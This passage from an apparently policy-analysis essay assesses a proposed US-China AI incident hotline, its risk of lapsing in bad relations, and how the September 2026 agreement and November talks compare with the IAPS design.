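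The most serious objection is that the arrangement would lapse when relations worsened. The maritime working group, AIRID's main model, once went more than two years without meeting (Clark, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). Godek and Elmgren can fairly answer that the meetings resumed, and that a two-year gap is better than a permanent end. But if an emergency had happened during that gap, no contacts would have been in post to handle it.

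The two governments could reduce this risk by separating the line from the meetings. The watch offices would then keep their staff and monthly tests even if either side suspended the coordinating group. A second rule could keep the civilian subgroups open if a military subgroup were suspended. A leader determined to cut all contact could override both rules, but would have to decide separately to close the line.

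American officials may also fear that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has for earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally at risk, because neither then has a reason to threaten to cut the line to win concessions. They see signs of this in the alarm that Anthropic's Claude Mythos caused among officials and experts in both countries, Xi's warning of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. It is less clear that the two governments feel equally at risk, since Bessent's remark that the talks depend on an American lead suggests that Washington still sees them partly as a way to use its leverage.

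### What the September agreement has adopted

The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 broadly resembles the IAPS proposals. It is bilateral, both leaders have endorsed it, and it sits beside a regular dialogue, where Elmgren and Koh thought it might fit best. Bessent described it as a way to communicate that is less formal than a treaty, which also matches their voluntary design. These features are fairly obvious for such a channel, and no public account credits IAPS with any of them.

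The governments have not publicly adopted the more detailed parts, including shared definitions, a message form, subgroups, an industry role and a review procedure. The only known threshold is in the American proposal, which would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). That is vaguer than the IAPS definition and much vaguer than the draft's numbers. Finance and trade officials lead the talks, rather than the hosts Elmgren and Koh had in mind.

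The agenda that a Chinese state-linked account published for the November talks comes closer, because its risk grading and reporting rules would cover two of AIRID's four functions. But the agenda left open whether failing to report would carry a penalty. Any penalty would conflict with the voluntary, non-punitive reporting that the 48-hour draft treats as most feasible, and would give officials a reason to argue that an incident fell below the threshold. By early December, neither government had announced the result of the talks or named an office to answer the line.
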